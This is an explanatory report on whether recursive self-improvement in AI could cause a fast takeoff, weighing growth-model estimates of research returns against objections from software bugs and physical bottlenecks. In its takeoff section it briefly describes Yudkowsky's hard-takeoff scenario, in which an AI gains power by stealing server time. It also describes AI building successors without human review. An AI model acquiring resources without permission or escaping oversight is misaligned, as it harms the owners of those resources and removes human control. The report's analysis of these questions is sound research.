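# Can recursive self-improvement cause a fast takeoff when software has bugs and AI depends on its environment?

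## The argument for an intelligence explosion and two objections to it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then contribute more to building the next ones, until machine ability far exceeds human ability. The mechanism is called recursive self-improvement. If it is strong enough, several years of progress could fit into a few months. Two objections hold that it cannot run so fast. The first is that software contains bugs, so a system that rewrites itself or builds its replacement will be held back by its own mistakes. The second is that an AI depends on the physical world, where making chips, building power stations and running experiments do not get faster just because the AI thinks faster.

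### From Good's machine to the AI laboratory

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) quotes this argument in full in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Good expected people to build only the first ultraintelligent machine, probably out of "vast artificial neural circuitry", and machines to design all the later ones.

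The first step follows from the definition, but the rest is only asserted, with the word "unquestionably." The philosopher David Chalmers later identified the assumption behind it, which he called the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next AI. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) restates the proof that Chalmers built on this thesis. If one AI can produce a slightly more capable AI, and the same holds for each AI after it, then some later generation is superintelligent. The proof does not establish how long each generation takes.

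Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned Good's sketch into something more like an engineering proposal. In the early 2000s he gave the name "seed AI" to a system built to analyse, modify and improve itself. He contrasted it with human culture, which has accumulated knowledge at a growing rate while the brains producing that knowledge have stayed much the same. A seed AI would improve the very system that makes the improvements. He expected a weak system to exhaust the few improvements it could find and then need its programmers to make it smarter. Whether self-improvement continues therefore depends on whether each round enables the system to find enough new improvements to sustain another.

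The current version of the argument is more about the work of a whole AI company, in which each model helps make the next, than about a single program that edits its own source code. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the growing delegation of this work to AI. The company argues that, given enough computing power, the trend points to a system that can design and develop its own successor without human help, though it adds that this has not happened yet and is not inevitable.

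### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. To make one, engineers first write programs that define the model's structure, spread its calculations over many thousands of chips and keep the work going when some chips fail. Other staff collect and filter data, including text, computer code, images and practice problems with answers that a program can check. Meanwhile, researchers test each proposed change by training one small model with it and another without it. They keep the changes that seem likely to help a large model too.

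The large training run comes next. The model starts as an enormous collection of random numbers, called weights. The training program gives the model a stretch of text, the model predicts what comes next, and the program measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. The model becomes capable as this process repeats over trillions of words, which takes weeks or months. The developer then trains it further on sample conversations and scored tasks. Before release, the developer tests the model on standard problems, and testers try to provoke faulty or dangerous behaviour.

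The final training run is a small part of the work of developing an AI model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing power went into final training runs in 2024. The rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly shape a public product. Anthropic divides the human work into engineering and research. Engineering covers the code, the infrastructure and the supervision of training, while research involves choosing experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next.

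A model's software therefore consists of code and weights. People and AI systems write the code and can read it line by line, but nobody writes the weights or can read them as a list of instructions. An AI that improves AI will mostly change the code, the data or the choice of experiments, and a training run then produces new weights. Editing a line of code takes seconds, but finding out what the edit does to a large model may take weeks.

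### Four claims under one name

People often mean different things by "recursive self-improvement". In a research note, two staff members of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, report that some writers use the term for any feedback from AI capabilities to AI development, while others reserve it for growth faster than exponential or for development without humans. From here on, the term has the first and weakest sense, and the stronger claims have their own names. The table follows the definitions of Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists led by METR's Tom Cunningham, and adds a last column showing what each claim leaves undecided.

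| Claim | Definition | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | The outputs of a system today return as inputs to it tomorrow | Whether progress speeds up at all; most technologies have such loops |
| R&D automatability | AI can make technical improvements on its own that at least equal those of human researchers, at equal cost | Whether companies replace their researchers, and whether progress speeds up if they do |
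| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI is enough to speed up progress in AI, with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute | How strong the acceleration is and how long it lasts |
| Intelligence explosion | AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time | How far a real system follows that curve before some limit stops it |

A compiler shows how little the first claim implies. Compilers translate code into machine instructions and make it run faster, and a compiler can do this to its own code. Yampolskiy supposes that the first pass might make the compiler 20% more efficient and the second 3%, with nothing left to gain after a few more passes. His figures are illustrative, but programmers are familiar with this pattern of diminishing gains.

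Good moved directly from the second claim to the fourth. Cunningham and colleagues object that a machine able to do all the research would not necessarily cause an explosion, because new ideas may become harder to find or a scarce input may limit the feedback loop. Full automation is also not strictly necessary for acceleration, since their definition holds the number of human researchers constant rather than setting it to zero.

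The last two rows differ in whether the doubling times add up to a finite total. Suppose that AI capability, on some agreed scale, doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. The times add up to 24 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. If the doublings instead take 12 months, then a half of that, a third, a quarter and so on, progress still accelerates forever, but the total time grows without limit, so capability is finite on every date. Nobody expects a physical machine to reach infinite capability. The dispute over fast takeoff is about the third row, and many writers narrow it further to a "software intelligence explosion", meaning self-sustaining acceleration that comes from better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips.

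### Speed and ceiling

Takeoff usually means the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far above that level. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long this transition lasts. According to *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading guide to the book, he called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days.

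The rest of this report uses "fast takeoff" more broadly than Bostrom does, to mean that progress that would have taken several years at the recent pace happens in months or less. A six-month takeoff can be fast by this definition but is only moderate by Bostrom's. Because the broader definition compares the pace of progress with an earlier pace, it can also apply to AI that has not reached the human level in everything. Bostrom's fastest cases depend on resources that already exist. In the scenario that Yudkowsky calls a hard takeoff, the AI makes its first large gains by rewriting its own software, or by buying or stealing time on other people's servers, before anyone has to build a chip factory.

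A fast takeoff does not require self-sustaining acceleration. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed level, five years of progress would take six months. Acceleration can also happen without a fast takeoff. If a doubling time shrank from twelve months to eleven over a decade, hardly anyone would notice. Rapid growth does not require superhuman minds, either. Yudkowsky points to a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which software copies of human brains do the work and the world economy doubles within months, although no agent in the model is smarter than a person.

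Improvement can also be fast and still reach a limit. Hall, writing on self-improving programs, grants that human intelligence may be able to create its equal, and that the equal could create another, but it does not follow that either can improve itself without limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. A kernel that already runs at 50% efficiency can improve by at most a factor of two, a gain an AI might achieve in an afternoon. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may be able to improve much further.

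### The five premises

To get from AI systems that help with research to a fast takeoff driven by feedback, the argument needs five premises.

- P1: AI can do the work of AI research. This includes the choice of what to try as well as the coding. Good made it true by definition; for real systems it is a matter of evidence, and an AI may handle most of the tasks and still leave people with the ones that set the pace.
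- P2: Better AI makes that research faster. An AI could match a good researcher and yet be so slow or expensive to run that it added little. Gains in capability have to become more research per month.
- P3: The gains outpace the rising difficulty of new ideas. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further step costs more effort, and growth models ask whether the extra ability covers the extra cost.
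- P4: Checks catch the errors made on the way, or the errors cost less than the gains. A change that seems to help may do damage elsewhere, and the damage may surface several versions later.
- P5: Inputs from outside the loop do not hold it back for long. These inputs include chips, electricity, fresh data and the time that experiments take. "For long" matters, since a wait of two years would be short in the history of technology and would still rule out a takeoff in months.

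According to *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom's formula sets the rate of change in intelligence equal to "optimization power" (the effort put into making a system smarter) divided by "recalcitrance" (how difficult that is). P1 and P2 concern optimization power, and P3 concerns recalcitrance. The two objections concern errors and missing inputs, which have no terms of their own in the formula.

### The objection from bugs

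This objection is to P4. Every large program contains errors, and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier has used that fact to argue against runaway machine intelligence. In its strongest form, the objection applies even if AI writes code as well as the best engineers, because each system helps build the next and can pass on its bugs. A bug that crashes the program does limited harm because somebody notices it, but a silent one passes the tests in use and enters the successor, which then writes code, filters data and designs tests with the fault inside it. If every change carries an independent 1% risk of such a bug, a hundred changes have only a 37% chance of all being clean. Nobody can proofread a model's weights, so a mistake in the training data or the scoring may show up only as slightly poorer judgement, perhaps about the very errors that the system has to catch. Human review is the usual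 remedy, but Anthropic has already found it to be a new bottleneck as AI writes more of the company's code. Waiting for reviewers would be too slow for a fast takeoff, and skipping review means relying on the system to find its own faults.

### The objection from the environment

This objection is to P5. An AI is an embedded agent, meaning that it is part of the world it acts on, runs on hardware in that world and is smaller than that world. It cannot tell by thought alone which of its ideas will work, so it has to test them, and its chips limit how quickly it can finish a training run. Suppose a research cycle takes ten weeks, with five weeks of thinking and coding and five of waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks a million times faster cuts the cycle to about five weeks, but further gains in intelligence barely shorten it because they speed up only the thinking and coding. More chips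 would shorten the wait, but the AI cannot produce them just by thinking. Anthropic itself says that chip fabrication, the expansion of the electricity grid and the bandwidth of connections could turn out to limit progress, and Cunningham and colleagues add data and human labour. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an online essay, rejects Bostrom's talk of a takeoff in days or hours because "Scientific and engineering projects simply do not work over timescales that short." Even in Yudkowsky's hard takeoff, the AI uses up the improvements within immediate reach and then has to email an order to a laboratory and wait for the proteins. The quick laboratories he mentions advertise a turnaround of seventy-two hours.

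## When feedback accelerates and when it fades

Whether P3 holds depends on how the extra research that better AI supplies compares with the extra research that each new improvement requires. Growth economists model this kind of comparison with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity. Cunningham and colleagues and several other groups now apply it to AI. In this equation, whether progress speeds up or dies down depends on the size of a single number.

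### The law of motion

The equation gives the rate of improvement, dA/dt:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computation needed to reach a given level of capability, so doubling A halves that computation. R is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that depends on the units.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for crowding. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress per month. Below 1, researchers duplicate some of each other's work. At 0.5, for example, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers.

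The exponent β (beta) describes how fast ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, δ × R^λ × A^(−β). If β were zero, a constant staff would raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, that percentage halves each time efficiency doubles.

So far people have supplied most of the research effort, and efficiency has grown at a fairly steady rate while the number of people doing the research has also grown. For efficiency's growth rate to stay constant, R^λ has to rise at the same rate as A^β, which happens when the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R equals λ/β. This ratio, r, is the returns to research. It is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research input doubles.

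Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. A software gain that halves the computation one AI researcher needs lets the same chips run two of them, so R rises in proportion to A. Writing R = cA and substituting, the growth rate becomes δ × c^λ × A^(λ−β). Only the exponent λ − β matters for the direction of change:

- If r is below 1, λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls as A rises, and each doubling takes longer than the last.
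- If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant and progress is exponential.
- If r is above 1, the growth rate rises with A. The doubling times shrink by a constant ratio, so this simple model reaches infinity on a definite date.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two such AIs. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen. The two AIs need three months to write the six papers, and the resulting four AIs need four and a half months to write the eighteen, so progress fades. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps rising by half each time, efficiency in this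 example would become infinite eight months after the start. Ideas become harder to find in both cases, but progress fades only if each doubling takes more than twice as many papers as the last.

Nothing obvious would hold r at exactly 1. Eth and Davidson suggest that people might keep r near 1 anyway, by putting up barriers when progress seems too fast and removing them when it seems too slow.

### Acceleration need not be fast

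Once r has passed 1, its size still matters a lot, as a worked example shows. With λ = 1, full automation and fixed hardware, suppose efficiency first doubles in six months, which is Eth and Davidson's rough estimate of the pace in 2025. Each later doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the one before | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
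|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 29 months | 148 months |
| 1 | 1 | 6 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2 months | 38 months |
| 3 | 0.63 | 3 days | 16 months |

At r = 1.2, the process accelerates and, in the model, ends in an explosion. But the ten doublings, which would take five years at the opening pace, still take more than three years, which is not a fast takeoff. At r = 3, the first two doublings take about ten months, and the remaining eight, which would take four years at the opening pace, take a little over six months. So if r exceeds 1, progress accelerates, but it isn't necessarily fast.

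The initial pace matters as much as r. Progress might be faster than it has been recently as soon as research is automated, because a developer with enough chips to train a frontier model can then use them to run many copies of it. Eth and Davidson estimate that this would probably be hundreds of thousands of copies for the systems of early 2025. But the first AI able to do all the research might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of expert thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people. Their ballpark guess is that the doubling time would fall from six months to one or two. If the first doubling took one month instead of six, every figure in the last column of the table would shrink by a factor of six, to 25, 10, 6 and 3 months.

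A feedback process that fades can still produce large gains first. In Eth and Davidson's example, r = 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, for a roughly thirtyfold gain in a bit under a year, and progress in later years is much slower. Davidson made the same point in a 2023 talk at Anthropic, saying that progress could temporarily run ten times as fast as before even if it eventually fizzles. This kind of takeoff depends on the size of the initial jump, which has to come from P1 and P2.

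Crowding, by contrast, slows acceleration. The sign of λ − β depends only on r, but how quickly progress accelerates or fades also depends on λ. If λ is 0.5 instead of 1, ten doublings at r = 3 take 26 months instead of 16, because much of the growing AI workforce duplicates its own work.

### Do ideas become too hard to find?

The case against P3 starts from the record of other industries. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom and colleagues studied research productivity across the economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite their finding that steady growth has required ever more research effort in fields from agriculture to semiconductors. The philosopher David Thorstad bases part of *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) on the same pattern.

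There is good reason to expect diminishing returns in AI research, since each idea can be discovered only once. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that the field has already used up: removing duplicated text from web training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI systems optimising algorithms on their own may run into diminishing returns quickly.

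All this shows that β is greater than zero, but an explosion only requires β to be smaller than λ. Davidson makes this point in his reply. In his version of the imaginary laboratory, the first doubling takes one AI three months and three papers. The second takes four papers, but two AIs write them in two months. The acceleration stops only if each doubling requires more than twice as much effort as the previous one, and Davidson says that whether it does is an empirical question.

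Feedback can accelerate progress even when improvements are getting harder to find. Suppose an industry's product doubles in performance every two years while its research staff doubles every ten. Each researcher's contribution to percentage growth halves every decade, but performance still doubles five times for each doubling of research effort, so r is 5. If the product itself could do the research, progress would explode. The industry grows steadily only because its researchers are people, whose numbers do not rise with the quality of the product.

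Yudkowsky had a more basic doubt about the historical record. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* he frames the question in terms of returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further improvement a mind gets by using its gains to improve minds. The scientists of 1970 and of today have much the same brains, so their record is evidence of what more minds of one kind can do, but reveals very little about better minds. He looks instead to human evolution, where natural selection kept producing more capable brains without any sign that each step required vastly more selection than the last. This is a fair reason to distrust a confident claim that recursive self-improvement can't cause a fast takeoff, but it is much weaker evidence that it can, because there is only one such case and nobody can convert brain evolution into a value of r for software.

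### What the estimates of r measured

Since r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, researchers can estimate it before AI does the research. Tadepalli collects the published figures, which come from Eth and Davidson and three other works: Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), *Estimating Idea Production*; Davidson and Houlden (2025), *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*; and Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*.

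| Source | What it measured | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Efficiency of computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Efficiency doubling times in several fields, against growth in research input | none listed | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Efficiency of computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Efficiency of computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
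| Ho and Whitfill | Efficiency of language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central values lie above 1, and most of the ranges include 1. The rows are also less independent than they look. Two of them concern computer vision, and Eth and Davidson rely on analyses by Epoch AI, a research organisation that also published Ho and Whitfill's piece. They take a value of 1.4 for image recognition from Epoch's work, with 90% of the probability between 0.8 and 2.4. They also report 0.8 for chess, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, 1.1 for linear programming, and 3.5 for programs that test whether a logical formula can be true. Software that helps to improve AI will resemble a language model more than a chess program, which is a reason to give the last row of the table extra weight. However, that row is one estimate from a short and noisy record.

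The numerators and denominators both have problems. Eth and Davidson concede that the number of researchers in a field only roughly measures research effort, since the average quality of researchers may have changed. Their computer vision figure refers to the computation needed to train a system, but the number of AI researchers that a stock of chips can run depends on the computation needed to operate each one. Researchers also had growing computing power for experiments when they made the historical gains. If that growth produced some of the gains, the estimates of r are too high for a world in which the stock of chips stays fixed.

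A further problem, which could be larger than all of these, is that most gains in efficiency may depend on training at larger scales. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Tadepalli, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the results to the largest scales. The innovations they studied accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training, and the remaining factor of about 2.6 would have appeared at any scale. If only the smaller factor counted on a fixed stock of chips, efficiency would have grown by about 9% a year, and r would be around 0.1.

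Cunningham and colleagues accept that the usual method of measuring algorithmic progress ignores this dependence, but they offer an explanation that makes it seem less severe. Developers were buying more chips every year, so they had reason to look mainly for ideas that help at larger scale. If the number of chips were fixed, researchers would look for other kinds of ideas, but no existing data show what they would find.

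### Is the feedback already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues also try to work out whether today's feedback is strong enough to accelerate progress by itself, while people still do much of the research. Their condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1.

The first is r, which they set at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. The third is the gain in capability from better algorithms. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models tested on many different benchmarks on one scale, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more training compute. Across models, the index rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7).

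Nobody has properly measured the second quantity, which is how much more research gets done when AI becomes one index point more capable. Cunningham and colleagues therefore solve for it. For 1 × x × 6.5 to exceed 1, x must exceed 0.15, so each point must raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7. By this reckoning, Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

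They then roughly estimate the actual figure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 together with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers estimated in a staff survey that Claude made them about four times as fast. A fourfold speedup over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, so the loop falls short of the threshold.

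The two numbers support that conclusion only weakly. The fourfold speedup is the engineers' own estimate, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also applies to human tasks, and research output rises by less because labour is only one input. Both are reasons to put the true figure below 9%. The survey also comes from the documentation of a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the speedup and the 16 points don't describe the same model.

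On the other hand, 9% is an average over the whole period since February 2025, and the effect of an extra point has probably grown during that time. If the entire fourfold gain had come from the last eight of the 16 points, the recent figure would be 17% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to keep increasing and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

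The threshold is no more certain. Published estimates of algorithmic progress include 1.5 times a year at small scale and ten times a year for all the software that goes into a model. If the rest of the calculation stays the same, ten times a year lowers the threshold to about 7%, so the estimate of 9% would exceed it, while 1.5 times a year raises the threshold to about 42%. Research inputs may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If inputs are growing faster but progress is the same, r is lower and the threshold is higher.

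The calibration is most useful for working out what to measure. It gives some reason to doubt that the loop sustained itself over the period as a whole, but hardly any indication of how far away the threshold is now.

### Why capability and efficiency both have to improve

The models so far treat research effort as a single quantity. Eth and Davidson, for example, count a new ability as a "doubling" if it increases the total cognitive output of AI as much as doubling its efficiency would. Tadepalli, a researcher at the institute GovAI, objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students can do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. By the same logic, enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one.

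He splits AI's contribution into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a unit of computing power does on those tasks. Being better at a task AI can already do counts as efficiency in his scheme, even if most people would call it capability. He holds the number of human researchers and the stock of chips fixed, and treats the tasks as complements, so plenty of one does not make up for a shortage of another.

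Suppose efficiency improves quickly and capability does not. AI does its own tasks almost for free, and the tasks that only people can do hold up everything else. Economists call this the Baumol effect. Tadepalli derives a ceiling on research output, relative to what the human staff could do alone:

1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here α is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily one task replaces another. At σ = 0, where no replacement is possible, an AI that does 90% of the tasks can raise output at most tenfold, however fast and cheap it becomes. At his preferred value of 0.61, the ceiling is about 370-fold. Further growth requires the share of tasks left to humans to keep shrinking.

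Feedback can also fade if AI learns to do nearly every task but does not become more efficient to run. The same chips then have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less computing power. In effect, the number of AI researchers stays constant, and their progress slows as new ideas become harder to find. An explosion therefore requires both AI's range of tasks and its efficiency to grow fast enough, and the slower of the two determines whether it happens.

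For each kind, Tadepalli computes a rate of return that has to exceed 1. The efficiency return is the r of the earlier sections, applied to the cost of running AI. He pools four estimates of efficiency growth, including the fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. The pooled estimate is 0.92 per year in logarithmic terms, or growth by a factor of about 2.5 each year. Staff at the leading AI companies has grown by 0.86 per year in the same terms. Dividing efficiency growth by staff growth gives a return of 1.07.

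The capability return takes more steps to estimate, because no one has a list of which AI research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli starts from the growth of METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time, and attributes 46% of that growth to software. He then assumes that research work has the same mix of short and long tasks as METR's test suite. On that assumption, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work left to people. This gives a capability return of 3.45, far above the threshold.

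Both returns are above 1 on these point estimates, but the inputs are very uncertain, so he also runs a simulation. He draws each of the six inputs 200,000 times from a range that reflects the published evidence and checks how often both conditions hold.

| Outcome | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both returns exceed 1, so progress accelerates | 49% |
| Only capability is fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency is fast enough | 7% |
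| Neither is fast enough | 7% |

Tadepalli says explicitly that the share in the first row is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. He chose the ranges to span what others have published, and different ranges would give a different share. The data are noisy and come from a period when people did most of the work of AI development. Some of the data also cover different periods, with staff growth measured mostly from late 2022 and the main figure for running costs covering April 2024 to November 2025. His model omits the computing power needed for experiments, which he calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. It represents an AI that is better than the best people at choosing what to research only as a gain in efficiency.

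His finding that efficiency is usually the limiting condition is more robust. Efficiency has the lower return in 80% of the draws, and knowing only its growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for knowing the other five inputs together. Feedback accelerates in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Capability may be less certain to meet its condition than its return of 3.45 suggests, though, because that figure depends on METR's software tasks being a good sample of AI research, and choosing a research direction does not look much like a long coding task.

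These results do not contradict those of Cunningham and colleagues, who study the feedback at its present strength. Tadepalli studies where the feedback would eventually lead if capability and efficiency kept responding to research as they have so far.

An efficiency return of 1.07 is also weak evidence for a fast takeoff. In the worked example above, where the first doubling takes six months, it shortens the time for ten doublings from 60 months to 49. In Tadepalli's simulation, the 95% interval for the lower of the two returns runs from 0.44 to 2.21. Ten doublings would take about 19 months at the upper end and more than two thousand years at the lower end, so the interval is compatible with nearly any view of P3.

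### Growth spurts

So far λ and β have been constants, so a process that starts accelerating never stops. Real software has many parts, and AI will help with some sooner than others. Cunningham and colleagues show how this can produce a burst of acceleration that fades.

They suppose that making a model involves two necessary processes with efficiencies A1 and A2. The computation that each one needs is the inverse of its efficiency, and the two amounts add up, so overall efficiency A follows from:

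1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

Suppose each process takes 50 units of computation at first, and AI can improve only the second. A tenfold improvement in the second process cuts the total from 100 units to 55. Another cuts it to 50.5, and no improvement to the second process can bring the total below 50. A 1% gain in A2 raises overall efficiency by 0.5% at the start, 0.09% after the first tenfold improvement, and 0.01% after the second. The feedback can easily be above the threshold at the beginning and far below it a few months later, even though AI is still improving the second process as quickly as before.

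A spurt can also end because the part AI is improving reaches its ceiling. An arithmetic kernel that starts at 50% efficiency, for example, can double its efficiency only once. In either case, acceleration resumes if AI learns to improve the new bottleneck. The result might be a single spurt that doubles AI's efficiency, or a long run of spurts that looks much like steady acceleration overall.

Which gains come first probably depends on how easily someone can check a result. Cunningham and colleagues expect large early gains in making finished models run faster, because a test gives an answer quickly, and smaller ones in the basic design of models, because a reliable answer can require an expensive training run. For the same reason, they think narrow abilities, such as optimising code, are more likely to accelerate in the near term than the broad abilities that matter to the economy. An AI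 could then become very good at improving algorithms, including the ones that give it this skill, with little effect on messier kinds of work. This separation might not last. They mention that a narrow system, while trying to raise its benchmark scores, could discover a method of learning from far fewer examples, which would quickly extend its progress to everything else.

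## The argument from software bugs

The growth model assumes that every improvement is real. The objection from bugs disputes this, and with it P4, the premise that checks catch the errors or the gains outweigh them. It has five steps:

1. Every large program contains errors.
2. A self-improving AI is a large program.
3. Each change it makes to itself or to its successor can add new errors.
4. The errors build up and make one another worse.
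5. The process therefore stalls or crashes.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. A frontier model consists mostly of weights, but ordinary code trains, runs and tests it. Whether the conclusion follows depends on how many errors go undetected, how much damage each one does, and whether these increase as the system grows.

### Why complex software goes wrong

The classic account is *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986), which separates the accidental difficulties of programming, such as awkward languages and slow machines, from the essential one, which is working out what all the parts should do and how they fit together. Programmers merge similar parts, so a bigger program has more different parts rather than more copies of the same part. These parts also interact. Ten parts form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so ten times as many parts can mean 110 times as many chances for two of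 them to clash. Nobody can list all the states a large program can get into, and new functions have side effects where no one looked.

Brooks predicted that no single invention, including AI, would make programming ten times as productive or reliable within a decade. Even a tool that removed every accidental difficulty would achieve a tenfold gain only if those difficulties took up more than nine-tenths of the work. This is a good argument against expecting too much from an AI that only types code faster. It doesn't apply to an AI that satisfies P1, because that AI does the conceptual work too.

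Lanier (2000) made a similar complaint, in *One Half a Manifesto*, about people who predicted runaway machine intelligence. Chips were doubling in speed about every year and a half, but he saw no comparable progress in software. He called the main problem brittleness: "Software breaks before it bends." As a program grows, old code comes to dominate it, and programmers spend more and more effort on subtle incompatibilities between parts that different people wrote for different purposes. Programmers in a hurry also take shortcuts that make the next programmer's job harder. Lanier thought this might happen even if the programmers weren't human.

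Lanier left open whether software is unwieldy because people make mistakes or because of the nature of software. As an analogy for the second possibility, he noted that germs adapt to a new drug quickly but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. He knew of no system in which the parts that change fast can also change a lot. AI development has a similar divide between quickly edited code and slowly trained weights. But Lanier claimed only that this trade-off between speed and extent of change might be inherent, and a handful of examples can't show that it is.

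### Does a self-modifying program have to crash?

A simpler version of the objection circulates on internet forums. A program that keeps rewriting itself will eventually write a version that crashes, and the halting problem supposedly proves that it can't predict this. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly tell, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever.

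Turing's theorem is about a checker that has to work on every program. Many particular programs are easy to check, such as a loop that counts from one to ten and then stops. A self-improving system only has to judge the successors it might build, and it can reject any that are too complicated to check. It can also run a candidate under a timer and discard it if it hasn't finished its task within an hour. Both rules reject some good candidates, which slows progress, but neither requires solving the halting problem. A program may also keep working even if there is no proof that it will.

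Yampolskiy makes the same distinction for Rice's theorem, which generalises Turing's result. According to this theorem, no method can test an arbitrary program for a non-trivial property such as being very intelligent. That is a problem for a system that searches blindly through all possible programs. Yampolskiy notes that programs designed for a specific purpose avoid this problem, although their designers still have to find out whether a new version is an improvement.

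If every change carries the same independent risk of a fatal error, and nothing can undo the error, then the system is certain to fail eventually. But a fast takeoff needs only a limited number of changes, and the risk doesn't have to stay the same. If it started at 1% and halved with each change, the system's total risk of failure would be at most 2%, however many changes it made.

The futurist David Wood (2010) suggested in *AI, buggy software, and the Singularity* that the risk might fall because an AI that fixes one bug in itself becomes more likely to find the next, harder one. He wondered whether a chain of such fixes could produce a huge jump in intelligence in a single afternoon. This assumes that the fixes make the AI better at finding bugs and add no new ones, which is the point in dispute.

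### Editing in place or building copies

How much harm a crash does depends on whether a working copy of the program remains. If each change has a one in ten chance of crashing the program, a program that edits its only copy has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of getting through a hundred changes. After a crash it can't repair itself, because the code that would make the repairs has stopped running.

A program can make each change to a copy of itself, start the copy and discard it if it crashes, so it still has the original. If 10% of changes cause a crash, the program needs about 111 attempts to get 100 changes that don't. Even if half of all changes cause a crash, it needs only 200. In general, a crash rate of p multiplies the work by 1/(1 − p), so crashes slow the process down without ending it. AI companies already work this way, since training a new model leaves the old one intact.

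Ordinary software reaches its users through a similar kind of selection. The first version of most programs doesn't work, and programmers test and rewrite it until it does. The fact that many possible programs crash doesn't mean that a carefully tested one will. A common answer is that debugging is much harder for a program that modifies itself. That is true if it edits itself in place, but a system that builds modified copies of itself can test their parts separately and try risky ideas on a small model first.

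Wood describes a Microsoft research project, coincidentally named Singularity, that takes the separation further. Its operating system runs each program in a sealed compartment, where it can't share memory with other programs or modify its own code. The designers say these restrictions make strong reliability guarantees possible. The same principle would suit a self-improving AI, which would keep its running version fixed and make all changes in its successor.

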